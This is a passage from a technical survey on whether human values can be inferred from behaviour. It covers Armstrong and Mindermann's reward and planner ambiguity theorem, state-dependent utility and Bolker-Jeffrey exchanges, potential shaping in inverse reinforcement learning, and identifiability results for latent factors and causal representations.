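- It has to measure every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the person must contain the size of such errors in every situation. In the degenerate pairs the errors are trivial: none at all in the first two, and the same loss at every step in the anti-greedy pair.
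- People's judgements about rationality vary. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Participants in another study disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing one set of judgements adds information that the policy doesn't contain.
- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to values for a very long time and haven't found one.

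This part of the case is weaker, and Armstrong and Mindermann present its conclusion as a conjecture. A pair can be long and still be the shortest way to produce the policy. If human brains contain something like a reward function and something like a planner, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might work by running the planner on the reward function. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain the true pair to reproduce the policy. Or the shortest program might divide the brain into parts that don't correspond to values or planning at all. Nobody knows which is true. The argument about the mirror pair doesn't depend on the answer, since it works however long the true pair is.

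Simplicity seems to serve physicists well, even though the same argument might appear to apply to them. They explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and they too could write down degenerate versions, such as a law that lists everything that happens. One difference is that rival laws usually predict different results for some experiment that a physicist could run, while compatible pairs predict the same results for every experiment on the person's behaviour. This is because the policy already contains those results.

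The result is also specific to one measure of simplicity. Machine-learning methods usually favour simple models through regularisation, a penalty on complexity during training. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's informal version of the argument, takes it as some evidence that regularisation would fail too, but notes that the proof doesn't clearly extend to that case.

### More situations and less computing time

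Watching people in many situations removes some kinds of ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that observing an agent in two environments determines its reward function up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two. Suppose someone carries an umbrella to work, and a covered walkway opens between their home and office. If they valued carrying the umbrella for its own sake, they would keep carrying it, but if they only wanted to stay dry, they would stop.

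That inference assumes a planner. The proof requires an agent that follows the softmax rule, and the walkway test requires someone who pursues what they want. The greedy pair also passes the test, because its reward function is derived from the person's whole policy, including what they do after the walkway opens. R_π rewards carrying the umbrella before the opening and leaving it at home afterwards. More observation helps an observer who has already settled on a planner, and it can show that a particular planner was wrong, but it can't identify the right one among all possible planners.

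Even with a realistic model of how an agent plans, its behaviour may not tell us enough about its values. People seem to discount the future hyperbolically, so a short delay matters much more to them when it starts today than when it starts next year. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the behaviour of such agents generally doesn't reveal enough about their reward function to identify the best policy for them.

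Limits on computation look like a more promising way to exclude strange planners, since a brain has to decide quickly. The greedy pair is slow when run literally, because it runs the policy again to score each available action. Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures of complexity that add running time, or its logarithm, to program length. The indifferent pair is unaffected, because it runs the policy once and never uses the reward function. They argue that the other two pairs can avoid the slowdown if the planner reads the reward function's source code, detects that it is a wrapper around a policy, and runs that policy once. This requires the extra assumption that planners receive the source code, and they only sketch the proof.

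Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which would exclude all three degenerate pairs. They reply that one could get around this requirement by using the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest. Neither suggestion rules out the mirror pair, because finding the worst option takes as much work as finding the best one, so a brain that could run p could also run −p.

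### Looking inside the person

Knowledge of the brain is a more serious challenge to the theorem, which covers only what an observer can learn from the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which looking inside the brain would help. Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely holding could beat her hand, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She matches his bet instead of folding. She may want his money and expect to win, or she may want to charm him by letting him win and expect to lose.

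Two short programs would make the same choice here. One estimates Alice's chance of winning from the cards and matches the bet if the chance is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and matches the bet if the chance is below one half. Anyone who could read the program would know what Alice wanted, as long as the variable labelled as her chance of winning represented that. Brains have no labels, so a neuroscientist would have to work out what each part represents, which also takes assumptions.

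Even a fully labelled program may not settle what an agent values. Armstrong describes an agent whose whole algorithm is to press one button repeatedly until an observer flips a switch, then press a second button until the observer flips it back. The agent might like the first button, so that the switch overrides its wishes. It might like the second, so that the switch lets it do what it wants. Or the switch might change what it likes. The same question arises about people whenever an advertisement or a drug changes what they do. Access to an agent's internals can therefore settle some cases that behaviour can't, like Alice's, but we still have to decide what counts as a value. A network that learns only from people's actions lacks even this access, since its data would include Alice's bets but not her reasons.

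### How people read one another

People work out one another's wishes all the time and often agree about them, which seems to show that the task is possible. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to people too, so people must share normative assumptions beyond simplicity. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) suggests that we do much of this through empathy, projecting our own preferences and beliefs onto the person we are watching.

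This reply explains how people infer each other's motives, but it doesn't show that their inferences are right. Two people may agree about a third person's motives and both be wrong, just as two networks with the same architecture can learn similar representations that don't match the true factors. Predicting the person's actions correctly doesn't show that the inferred motives are right either, because the mirror pair predicts the same actions. It is still reasonable to trust human judgement in familiar cases, where we can also ask the person about their motives.

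People's statements about themselves are evidence only to someone who can already interpret them. Armstrong argues that adding psychology papers, fiction and the behaviour of every human being to the data would not remove the problem, since writing and speaking are also behaviour. One simple explanation of all this data is that everyone is always rational and uses words to get results, as a dishonest politician does. A more intelligent algorithm would have the same problem, because it would still have no reason to interpret the words as people intend them.

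It is an open question how much a system would need to be told to infer people's values from their behaviour. The assumption that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want would exclude both the anti-greedy pair and the mirror pair. A reader of Armstrong's informal version proposed adding everyday examples, such as the fact that someone who picked up a kitchen knife made a sandwich and didn't stab themselves. Armstrong answered that ruling out the known bad candidates leaves a huge number of others, and that nobody had stated the natural assumptions precisely enough to make the method work. The reader replied that each example rules out a large class of reward functions, not just one. The theorem shows that some assumption is necessary but not how many would be enough, so it doesn't settle the disagreement. Another participant noted that even the better-than-chance assumption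 could be wrong in places, since people's actions may be making the distant future worse than random actions would.

Armstrong describes a hopeful possibility, in which an algorithm learns the basic distinction between preferences and biases from a few labelled examples, then learns the rest from everything people have written on the subject. In the gloomy possibility, the categories are too tangled for this. The bias that lets irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, for instance, is formally very close to a matter of taste and quite unlike racial bias or hindsight bias. An algorithm that had learned from a few examples would then go wrong on cases unlike them.

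### Two kinds of rival explanation

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument has the same form as the theorem on unlabelled data. Both construct, from a true explanation, a rival that fits the data exactly, so no amount of data can distinguish the two explanations. The arguments differ in what the observer knows and in how wrong the rival can be.

| | Unlabelled data | Known behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| What the observer has | Unlimited observations, but no knowledge of the mixing function | The complete policy and full knowledge of the environment |
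| How the rival arises | An invertible function mixes the factors | A different planner makes up for a different reward function |
| What happens to the true values | They survive, mixed with other factors | They may vanish or change sign |
| Does a preference for simplicity help? | Possibly, if the true mixing function is the simpler one | Not against the mirror pair, and probably not against the degenerate pairs |

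Rotating a value into a belief loses no information, and anyone who learned the angle could undo it. But the zero reward function contains no information about the person, so their values can't be recovered from it. A change of sign would lead an assistant to get someone wet instead of keeping them dry, although sign changes count as harmless in work on latent factors.

Armstrong connects the two problems by arguing that any variable one can extract from a policy in a simple or natural way will typically mix preferences, beliefs and biases. If a researcher ran principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in a dataset, on a person's policy, each component should be a mixture. This claim is stronger than what the proofs establish, which is that simplicity can't guarantee a clean separation. A particular network, trained on particular people, could still have a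 component that closely follows their values, but a researcher would need some independent way of telling what those people value to recognise it.

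## Why can beliefs and values be exchanged even in a rational agent?

Suppose an observer knows that a person is perfectly rational, meaning they always pick the option with the highest expected utility given what they believe. This rules out two of the four people in the umbrella example, the erratic chooser and the mirror image. It doesn't rule out the person who doubts the rain, whose stronger dislike of getting wet makes up for the doubt. That person and the baseline person make the same choice about every umbrella, light or heavy.

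Economists still use bets to find out what people believe, an idea that Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage developed between the 1920s and the 1950s. But whether someone carries an umbrella depends on both how likely they think rain is and how much they mind getting wet. In the same way, whether they accept a bet depends on both how likely they think they are to win and how much they value the payoff.

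### Bets on the weather

Suppose someone can have one of two free tickets. The rain ticket pays £10 if it rains tomorrow, and the dry ticket pays £10 if it doesn't. The person is indifferent between the dry ticket and a coin toss that gives them the rain ticket on heads and nothing on tails, so the rain ticket is worth twice as much to them. If £10 is worth the same to them in any weather, they put the chance of rain at two thirds. But £10 might be worth more to them in the rain, when it would pay for a taxi, or more on a dry day, when they could spend it at an outdoor market.

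| Reading | Believed chance of rain | Utility of £10 if it rains | Utility of £10 if it stays dry | Value of rain ticket | Value of dry ticket | Rain ticket is better if the real chance of rain is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a taxi | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | above 1/3 |
| Likes the market | 0.8 | 2.5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | above 2/3 |
| Values £10 equally | 2/3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | above 1/2 |

Economists call utility state-dependent if the same outcome is worth more in some states of the world than in others. Let p(s) be the probability a person gives to state s, and u(s, x) the utility of outcome x in that state. A bet f that yields outcome f(s) in state s then has expected utility

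Σ p(s) u(s, f(s)).

In the expected utility formula, probability and utility appear only as a product. We can replace p with any other probabilities p′ that are above zero in every state if we also replace u(s, x) with p(s)u(s, x)/p′(s). Every bet keeps its expected utility, so every choice stays the same. *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021) points out that we could therefore assign the same beliefs to all rational people, such as an equal probability for every state, and attribute all the differences in their behaviour to their values.

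The difference between the readings matters to anyone who knows more about the weather than the person choosing a ticket. Both people would choose the rain ticket themselves, but if a reliable forecast puts the chance of rain at 60%, an assistant should give the rain ticket to the person who needs a taxi and the dry ticket to the person who likes the market.

*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) lists insurance, medical decisions, house purchases and legal judgments among the settings where utility depends on the state of the world. For example, someone who buys little health insurance may think illness is unlikely, or may expect to have little use for money when ill.

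Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, gives the example of Democrats and Republicans who report very different chances that a given candidate will win an election. Researchers who want honest answers often use a scoring rule, which pays people according to their stated probability and the actual result. Under such a rule, honesty is the best strategy only if the prize is worth the same to a person whoever wins. Suppose a Democrat thinks her candidate has an even chance and would value the prize twice as much after a victory. If the rule pays in chances of winning a fixed prize, her best report is (0.5 × 2)/(0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1), or two thirds. A Republican who also thinks the chance is even, but would value the prize twice as much if the Democrat lost, would report one third. The two would seem to disagree sharply although their beliefs are identical. Tsakas argues that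 it matters whether a survey has found real polarisation of beliefs or mere exaggeration, because only the former could cause extreme political reactions.

Bets can't even show whether a person thinks something is possible. As Baccelli notes, giving a state zero probability has the same effect on choices as not caring what one gets in that state. Someone who would pay nothing for a ticket that pays out only after a nuclear war may think such a war is impossible or that money would be useless after it.

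Even with this exchange, a person's choices reveal more about their values than about their beliefs. Multiplying all the utilities in a state by the same positive number doesn't change which outcomes the person prefers in that state, or which differences between outcomes matter more to them. Baccelli concludes that, except in states with zero probability, the choices essentially identify the person's desires but not their beliefs. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to isolate values, but the choices don't show how much the person cares about outcomes in one state compared with another, which the assistant needed to know to pick the right ticket.

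Baccelli also describes a less familiar exchange, in which both beliefs and utilities depend on what the person does. Suppose a superstitious person thinks that carrying an umbrella cuts the chance of rain from 50% to 25%. If they also value staying dry under an umbrella in the rain twice as much as someone without the superstition, probability times utility for that outcome is the same for both people. With a matching change to the utility of carrying an umbrella on a dry day, the two people behave identically.

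### Unique by convention

In 1954, Savage proved that if a person's choices satisfy certain axioms, exactly one set of probabilities will reproduce them, assuming the utility function is the same in every state. For the tickets, that assumption leads to the third row of the table, with a two-thirds chance of rain, whichever row is true.

Savage included axioms that seem to justify this restriction. Roughly, they require a person to rank outcomes the same way in every state, and to prefer betting on the same events whatever the prize. Someone who prefers an umbrella to sunglasses in the rain, but sunglasses to an umbrella in the sun, violates them. The person who needs a taxi doesn't, because every sum of money is worth twice as much to them when it rains, so they rank the sums the same way in any weather. Stricter axioms about preferences wouldn't help, because all three readings of the tickets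 describe the same preferences, so they would all satisfy such an axiom or all violate it.

Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann's 1963 version of the theory adds lotteries with known chances, such as spins of a roulette wheel. These make it easier to measure utility within a state, but Tsakas points out that they don't remove the need to assume state-independence. A person's choices can show that some state-independent account fits them, but not that it is the true one.

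*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* therefore describes state-independence as a convention, which no choice could refute. The convention is harmless for predicting bets. But an observer who takes the two thirds to be the person's belief about rain may be wrong about both the person's beliefs and values, even if they predict every bet correctly. Economists have suggested ways to do without the convention, though *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) says that most of them need complex and cumbersome data.

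### Desirability without outcomes

It is hard to describe outcomes so precisely that their values don't depend on beliefs, as Broome (1990) explains in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*. "£10" is worth different amounts in different weather, while the more specific "a taxi ride home in the rain" might have a fixed value. But one of Savage's own examples of an outcome was a refreshing swim with friends. A swimmer may get cramp and then drown, so the value of the swim depends on how likely the person thinks these are. The value of any ordinary outcome depends on beliefs in this way, though the value of a completely described possible world might not.

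The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a theory that doesn't need pure outcomes, and Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. In this theory people have preferences between propositions, such as "it rains" or "I go for a swim". Each proposition A has a probability P(A) and a desirability U(A). If A can come true in two incompatible ways, A₁ and A₂, its desirability is their average, weighted by probability:

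U(A) = [P(A₁)U(A₁) + P(A₂)U(A₂)] / P(A).

Bolker also assumed that every proposition divides into more specific ones, so the averaging never reaches a level where beliefs stop mattering.

Let W(A) = P(A)U(A), the product of probability and desirability. Bolker proved that a person's preferences don't determine P and W separately. We can replace them with

P′ = cW + dP and W′ = aW + bP

without changing any preference, as long as the numbers a, b, c and d meet three conditions:

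- ad − bc > 0, which stops the ranking from reversing.
- cW(T) + d = 1, where T is a proposition that is certain to be true. This gives T a new probability of 1.
- cW(A) + dP(A) > 0 for every proposition A that could be true, which keeps all the new probabilities positive.

The new desirability is W′/P′, which equals (aU + b)/(cU + d).

For example, someone might think sun and rain equally likely tomorrow and give them desirabilities of 1 and −1, so W is 0.5 for sun and −0.5 for rain. Setting a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1 leaves W unchanged and adds half of it to each probability. Sun now has probability 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 and desirability 0.5/0.75 = 2/3, while rain has probability 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 and desirability −0.5/0.25 = −2. With these constants, the third condition requires every original desirability to be above −2.

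The table divides sun and rain further, according to whether the person spends the day outdoors.

| Proposition | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, outdoors | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| Sun | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Sun, indoors | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Rain, indoors | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.19 | −0.67 |
| Rain | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |
| Rain, outdoors | 0.25 | −1.5 | 0.06 | −6 |

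Both versions rank the six propositions in the same order, but the first describes someone who has no idea what the weather will do and mildly prefers sun, while the second describes an optimist who dreads getting caught in the rain. They also differ on whether being outdoors is evidence of sun. In the first version, the chance of sun is 50% whether or not the person is outdoors. In the second, it is 87.5% if they are outdoors and 62.5% if they are indoors.

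This exchange changes values more than the ticket exchange, which at least preserved comparisons between utility differences within a state. In the first version, moving from "rain, outdoors" to "rain, indoors" is exactly as big an improvement as moving from "sun, indoors" to "sun, outdoors", but in the second it is more than ten times as big.

We can still infer something about beliefs from the preferences. If two propositions are equally desirable, the ratio of their probabilities is the same in every version. Being outdoors and being indoors both have a desirability of 0 here, and both keep their probability of 0.5. The preferences also fix probabilities completely if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit, since any c other than zero would then make some probability negative. But Broome says it is unclear what is special about the preferences of someone whose desirabilities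 are unlimited in this way, so it would be hard to tell whether a real person meets this condition.

Savage's theory determines more about a person's beliefs and values because it uses more preferences. It requires the person to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including gambles that couldn't happen, such as one in which a coin toss decides tomorrow's weather. Jeffrey's theory uses only preferences about the world as the person believes it to be, which Jeffrey considered its main advantage.

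Critics object that Jeffrey's theory confuses evidence with causes. Suppose you and a twin who thinks like you must each decide, separately, whether to be nice or nasty. You do better by being nasty whatever your twin does, but you both do better if both are nice than if both are nasty. In Jeffrey's theory, being nice is more desirable because it is good evidence that your twin will be nice too, although it doesn't cause this. Broome replies that the objection applies to the theory as a guide to decisions, but not as an account of how good it would be if a proposition were true. On this view, Bolker's result concerns an observer who knows how a person values possible events, which may differ from knowing what they would choose.

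### A change of axes

We can draw each proposition as a point, with P on the horizontal axis and W on the vertical axis. Its desirability is the slope of the line from the origin to the point. The transformation in the example moves each point sideways by half its height, to the right if it is above the horizontal axis and to the left if it is below. This changes the slopes but preserves their order.

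This is a change of axes, like the 45-degree rotation that turned a value and a belief into two mixtures, except that each point is now a proposition one person is considering rather than a person. The change must preserve that person's preference ranking, whereas the rotation had to preserve the distribution of factors across a population. A mirror image is therefore impossible here, because reversing W while leaving P alone would reverse every preference.

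A network trained to predict this person's preferences could store P and W, or P′ and W′, and would predict equally well with either pair. The two pairs are equivalent under theories that treat representations as equivalent when an invertible linear map connects them. This is only an analogy, because Bolker's theorem is about preferences, and a network might predict them without storing anything like a probability.

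### Preferences about conditionals

Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, shows that a larger set of preferences would determine a person's beliefs. He adds conditional prospects, such as "if it is sunny, I am outdoors". If a proposition that is certain to be true has a desirability of 0, the value of "if f, then g" in his theory is

P(f) × [U(f and g) − U(f)].

This is the improvement that g would make if f were true, multiplied by the probability that f is true. That probability doesn't cancel out, so this quantity can distinguish the two versions in the weather table. In the first version, "if it is sunny, I am outdoors" and "if it rains, I am indoors" are each worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the person is indifferent between them. In the second, the sunny conditional is worth 0.75 × 0.19 = 0.14 and the rainy one is worth 0.25 × 1.33 = 0.33, so the person prefers the rainy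 one.

Bradley proves that with enough preferences of this kind, beliefs are unique and desirabilities are unique except for the unit of measurement. He doesn't need state-independence, because his axioms let the value of an outcome depend on the condition attached to it. But the proof requires neutral propositions, perhaps about a coin toss, that make no difference to how the person feels about other things. It also requires a very rich set of prospects. For any two propositions, for instance, some mitigating circumstance must make the first exactly as desirable as the second, which Bradley acknowledges is a strong condition. He also says that a person's choices reflect their attitudes to conditional prospects only indirectly. An observer could ask about these attitudes, but would then have to interpret the answers.

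### Choices that lead to other choices

Many choices affect which options a person will have later, and this creates more room for exchanges. A person's behaviour then depends on three things:

- r(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s.
- p(s′ | s, a), the probability they give to ending up in state s′ as a result.
- γ, the discount factor, which is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later.

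We can keep the assumption of perfect rationality by following the economic models, in which choices look random only because the observer can't see all the person's reasons. Fixing the scale of these unseen reasons sets β to 1, so capabilities are not in question. Let Q(s, a) be the total value of taking action a in state s, including everything that may follow. It satisfies

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], where V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a).

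V(s) is the value of being in state s before choosing an action. The log-odds of choosing action a over action a′ are Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′), so the policy determines only the differences between Q values within the same state.

With two states and two actions, the policy consists of two free numbers, one probability for each state. There are nine unknowns: four rewards, four believed transition probabilities (one for each combination of state and action) and the discount factor. The gap grows quickly with the size of the problem. With ten states and three actions, the policy has 20 free numbers and there are 301 unknowns.

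Suppose someone at home can either walk to a café or stay in, and staying in has a reward of 0. At the café they have a coffee, and either action then takes them home in one step. They walk to the café 68% of the time, and at least four kinds of people would do this.

| Reading | Reward for walking | Reward at the café | Believed chance that the walk ends at the café | γ | Walks now | Walks once the path to the café is closed |
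|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the coffee | −1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 68% | 27% |
| Doubts the café is open | −1 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 68% | 27% |
| Impatient | −1 | 7.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 68% | 27% |
| Enjoys the walk | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 68% | 73% |

Like the person who doubts the rain, the second person has a stronger desire that makes up for their doubt, which is about whether the café will be open. If they learned that it was always open, they would walk 88% of the time, while the other three would walk as often as before. The impatient person also wants the coffee more than the first person does but gives less weight to anything in the future, so a longer walk would put them off more than it would the first person.

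### Potential shaping

The person who enjoys the walk has the same beliefs and discount factor as the person who wants the coffee, and differs only in their rewards. Their case is an example of potential shaping, a way of changing rewards that leaves behaviour unchanged. Choose any function h that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward with

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s).

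Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the policy stays the same. In the notation used here, the argument runs as follows:

1. Guess that the new Q values are the old ones minus h(s), so that Q_h(s, a) = Q(s, a) − h(s).
2. Subtracting the same number from every Q value in a state subtracts that number from V, so V_h(s′) = V(s′) − h(s′).
3. Put this into the equation for Q. The right-hand side is r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s) + γE[V(s′)] − γE[h(s′)]. The two terms in γE[h(s′)] cancel and leave Q(s, a) − h(s), as guessed. The equation has only one solution, so the guess is correct.
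4. Since h(s) is the same for every action in a state, the differences between Q values don't change, and neither does the policy.

In the café example, let h be 0 at home and 4 at the café. The reward for walking rises from −1 to −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1, the reward at the café falls from 4 to 0, and the reward for staying in remains 0. The original rewards describe a person who dislikes walking and loves coffee, while the new ones describe a person who likes walking and doesn't care about coffee.

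Kang notes that if the transition probabilities and the discount factor are known, potential shaping is the only ambiguity left in the rewards. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved this for the economic models in 2002. The ambiguity is still serious because the new reward has a belief built into it. The 2 units that moved to the walk are the coffee's 4 units after discounting, and they are correct there only as long as the walk leads to the café.

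This is why equivalent rewards predict different behaviour when the transitions change. Suppose the path closes, so that anyone who sets out ends up back at home, and everyone knows this. Both actions now lead to the same place, so the log-odds of walking equal the reward for walking. They are −1 for the person who wants the coffee, who therefore walks 27% of the time, and 1 for the person who enjoys the walk, who walks 73% of the time. An observer who had attributed the wrong reward to the person would have predicted their behaviour perfectly until the path closed. To keep the two rewards equivalent, we would have to recalculate the shaping term with the new transitions, which would give a different reward function.

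Economists often make the rewards unique by fixing the reward for one action in each state, usually at zero. Kang calls this a normalisation, since it doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong value can lead to wrong predictions about new circumstances. The café example supports their warning. Suppose an economist correctly sets the reward for staying in to zero, but also sets the reward for one of the actions at the café to zero, which is wrong for someone who wants the coffee. Then the only rewards that fit are those of the person who enjoys the walk. The model reproduces the 68% exactly, but wrongly predicts that the person will walk more often once there is no coffee.

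## What extra information makes hidden factors recoverable?

Closing the path to the café revealed a difference between two people who had behaved the same way until then. Theorems on recovering hidden factors use changes in circumstances similarly. Data from a single environment (one set of conditions) can't identify the true factors, because some remixing of them fits the data equally well. But a remixing that fits one environment usually fails in another, so a researcher with data from enough environments can often rule out all the wrong remixings.

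Almost all of these theorems assume that the mixing function stays the same in every environment, so that only the distribution of the factors changes. They also assume that the function is injective, which means that different factors never produce the same observation. The umbrella record breaks the second assumption, since the baseline person and the mirror image take the umbrella equally often whatever the forecast. Adding environments can undo a mixing only if the data contain the information needed to tell the factors apart.

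### A variable that shifts the factors

An auxiliary variable u is an extra observed quantity, such as a label, a time or a context, that shifts the distribution of the hidden factors. The identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE) of Khemakhem and colleagues gives the factors a separate distribution for each value of u. Once u is known, the d factors must be independent of each other, and each must have a density of the form

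p(zᵢ | u) = Qᵢ(zᵢ) exp(λᵢ₁(u)Tᵢ₁(zᵢ) + … + λᵢₖ(u)Tᵢₖ(zᵢ)) / Zᵢ(u).

The functions Q and T are the same for every u, the weights λ depend on u, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. For a Gaussian factor whose mean and variance both change, the T functions are z and z², so k is 2. If the mean stays at zero and only the variance σ² changes, the only T function needed is z², with weight −1/(2σ²), so k is 1.

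The 45-degree rotation shows how u helps. When z₁ and z₂ both have variance 1, the rotated factors w₁ and w₂ are independent, so they fit as well as the true ones. Suppose that under a second value of u, z₁ has variance 4 and z₂ still has variance 1. Then w₁ and w₂ have a correlation of 0.6, which rules them out because the model requires independent factors under every value of u. Halving z₁ before rotating would give independent factors under the second value, but they would have a correlation of −0.6 under the first, so this mixture is ruled out too.

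The change has to affect the factors differently. If the variances of z₁ and z₂ both rose to 4, the cloud of points would stay round and the rotated factors would still fit the data.

We can see how u exposes the factors by comparing how common the same observation x is under two values of u. The mixing function stretches the density in some places and squeezes it in others, but it does so equally for both values, so its effect cancels:

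log p(x | u) − log p(x | u₀) = log p(z | u) − log p(z | u₀).

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.375z₁² − 0.69. An observation with z₁ = 0 is half as common under the second value of u as under the first, while one with z₁ = 2 is about 2.2 times as common. A researcher can estimate the left-hand side without seeing z. This gives them z₁² for every observation, up to a scale factor and an added constant, however complicated the mixing function is.

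A third value of u that changed only the spread of z₂ would reveal z₂² in the same way. Usually each value of u changes many factors at once, and each comparison with u₀ gives one equation. There are dk unknown quantities T, so the theorem requires u₀ and dk other values of u whose changes in the weights, relative to u₀, are linearly independent (no change is a linear combination of the others). For five factors with varying means and variances, that is 11 values in total.

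Solving the equations recovers the T quantities up to an invertible linear map, which could still mix them. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that in most cases this map only reorders the factors, leaving each one known up to a rescaling that may be nonlinear. An important exception in practice is when the factors are Gaussian and u shifts only their means. Rotating the factors then gives new ones that are also Gaussian, independent and shifted for every u, so no number of u values can rule out the rotation. A context that only raises or lowers everyone's average is therefore not enough.

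Khemakhem and colleagues simulated a time series with five factors, divided it into 40 segments, and used the segment number as u. The iVAE's estimates had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true factors, while an ordinary variational autoencoder and two variants designed for disentanglement failed to recover them. An earlier method, which trains a network to predict the segment from the data, did almost as well. But it failed on data where one observed variable was enough to identify the segment, because the network could then predict the segment without separating the factors.

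*I Don't Need u* (2021) lists the ideal conditions that the iVAE guarantee requires: an infinitely flexible model, an approximation that can match the true distribution of the factors given the data, infinite data, and training that finds the best possible solution. Khemakhem and colleagues withdrew their claim that the theorem covers discrete observations after finding an error in the proof. Their experiments suggest that recovery is possible with discrete data too, but the proof doesn't cover the most common records of human behaviour, such as words, clicks and yes-or-no choices, because they are discrete.

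### Changing one factor at a time

The iVAE requires factors to be independent once u is known, which excludes cases where one factor influences another. Causal representation learning allows such influences. Each factor has a mechanism, meaning its distribution given its direct causes. The approach uses interventions, which change one factor's mechanism and leave the others unchanged.

*Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (Varici, Acartürk et al., 2024) gives the example of a robot arm photographed by a fixed camera. The hidden factors are its joint angles, and the observations are the images. Suppose the elbow angle normally depends on the shoulder angle. In the terminology of *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal et al., 2022), a do-intervention fixes the elbow at one angle. A perfect intervention, which other papers call "hard", lets the elbow move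 at random but removes the shoulder's influence on it. A soft intervention changes how the elbow moves and may leave that influence in place.

The target of an intervention is the factor it changes. Because the factors are unobserved, the target is often unknown. For example, a researcher may have several piles of photographs without knowing which joint was changed in each pile. The photographs also don't have to come in pairs showing the same pose before and after a change.

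A proof by von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, shows why a change confined to one factor marks that factor out:

1. Take two environments with different perfect interventions on the elbow. All the other mechanisms are the same in both, so they cancel when we divide one density by the other, as does the effect of the mixing function. The ratio of the densities at an image x is therefore a function r of the elbow angle alone.
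2. Suppose a rival representation also fits both environments, and explains the difference by two perfect interventions on one of its own factors, ẑ. By the same reasoning, the ratio is a function of ẑ alone.
3. The two functions have to agree for every image. If r always rises or always falls with the elbow angle, then changing the rival's other factors while holding ẑ fixed can't change the elbow angle.
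4. The elbow angle therefore depends only on ẑ, and the rival has isolated it, apart from a change of scale.

Comparing a single intervention with ordinary data is less informative, because the ratio then contains the elbow's ordinary mechanism. That mechanism depends on the shoulder, so the ratio can vary with both angles. Unrestricted models therefore generally need two perfect interventions per factor. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that one per factor is enough when there are only two factors, provided that the intervened and ordinary mechanisms don't match in a finely tuned way.

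Varici and colleagues turn the same idea into an algorithm. It uses the score, which is the slope of the log-density in each direction. Between two perfect interventions on the same factor, the score changes only in that factor's direction. The algorithm therefore searches for the representation in which the score changes in the fewest coordinates between environments.

### Ties that soft interventions leave

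An example from Squires and colleagues shows what can go wrong without a perfect intervention on every factor. Let e₁ be random noise that is independent of z₂, and suppose that

z₁ = e₁ − z₂, x₁ = −2z₁ + 2z₂ and x₂ = 2z₁ − z₂.

The second factor influences the first, and we observe two mixtures of them. Substituting for z₁ gives

x₁ = −2e₁ + 4z₂ and x₂ = 2e₁ − 3z₂.

A rival model with two unrelated factors, e₁ and z₂, therefore produces the same data. An environment that changes the spread of z₂ doesn't separate the models, because both contain z₂. A soft intervention that changes only the spread of e₁ doesn't separate them either.

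A perfect intervention on z₁ removes the influence of z₂, so z₁ = e₁. The observations become x₁ = −2e₁ + 2z₂ and x₂ = 2e₁ − z₂. The rival's mixing function can produce these observations only if the rival's first factor equals e₁ + z₂. The intervention would then have made two unrelated factors depend on each other, but a perfect intervention can only remove a dependence.

Squires and colleagues prove that if the mixing and the influences between factors are linear, ordinary data and one perfect intervention per factor are enough to recover everything up to order and scale. If even one factor has no intervention, different models can fit the data equally well. Soft interventions, apart from those that change only the noise, recover which factors lie upstream of which, but not the factors themselves.

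### How many environments?

Allowing more complicated mixing functions requires stronger assumptions about the factors or more interventions. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) allows almost any injective mixing function but requires Gaussian factors with linear influences between them. One perfect intervention per factor is then still enough, even if the targets are unknown. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) instead restricts the mixing function to a polynomial and uses do-interventions to recover the factors up to order, shift and scale. In its experiments on images, recovery improved with the number of different do-interventions on each factor.

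Von Kügelgen and colleagues require the mixing function to be smooth and invertible, but otherwise restrict neither it nor the form of the influences among factors. They need two perfect interventions per factor, and the researcher must know which pairs of environments share a target. *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) removes the need to know these pairs, but identifies estimating score differences as the main practical obstacle.

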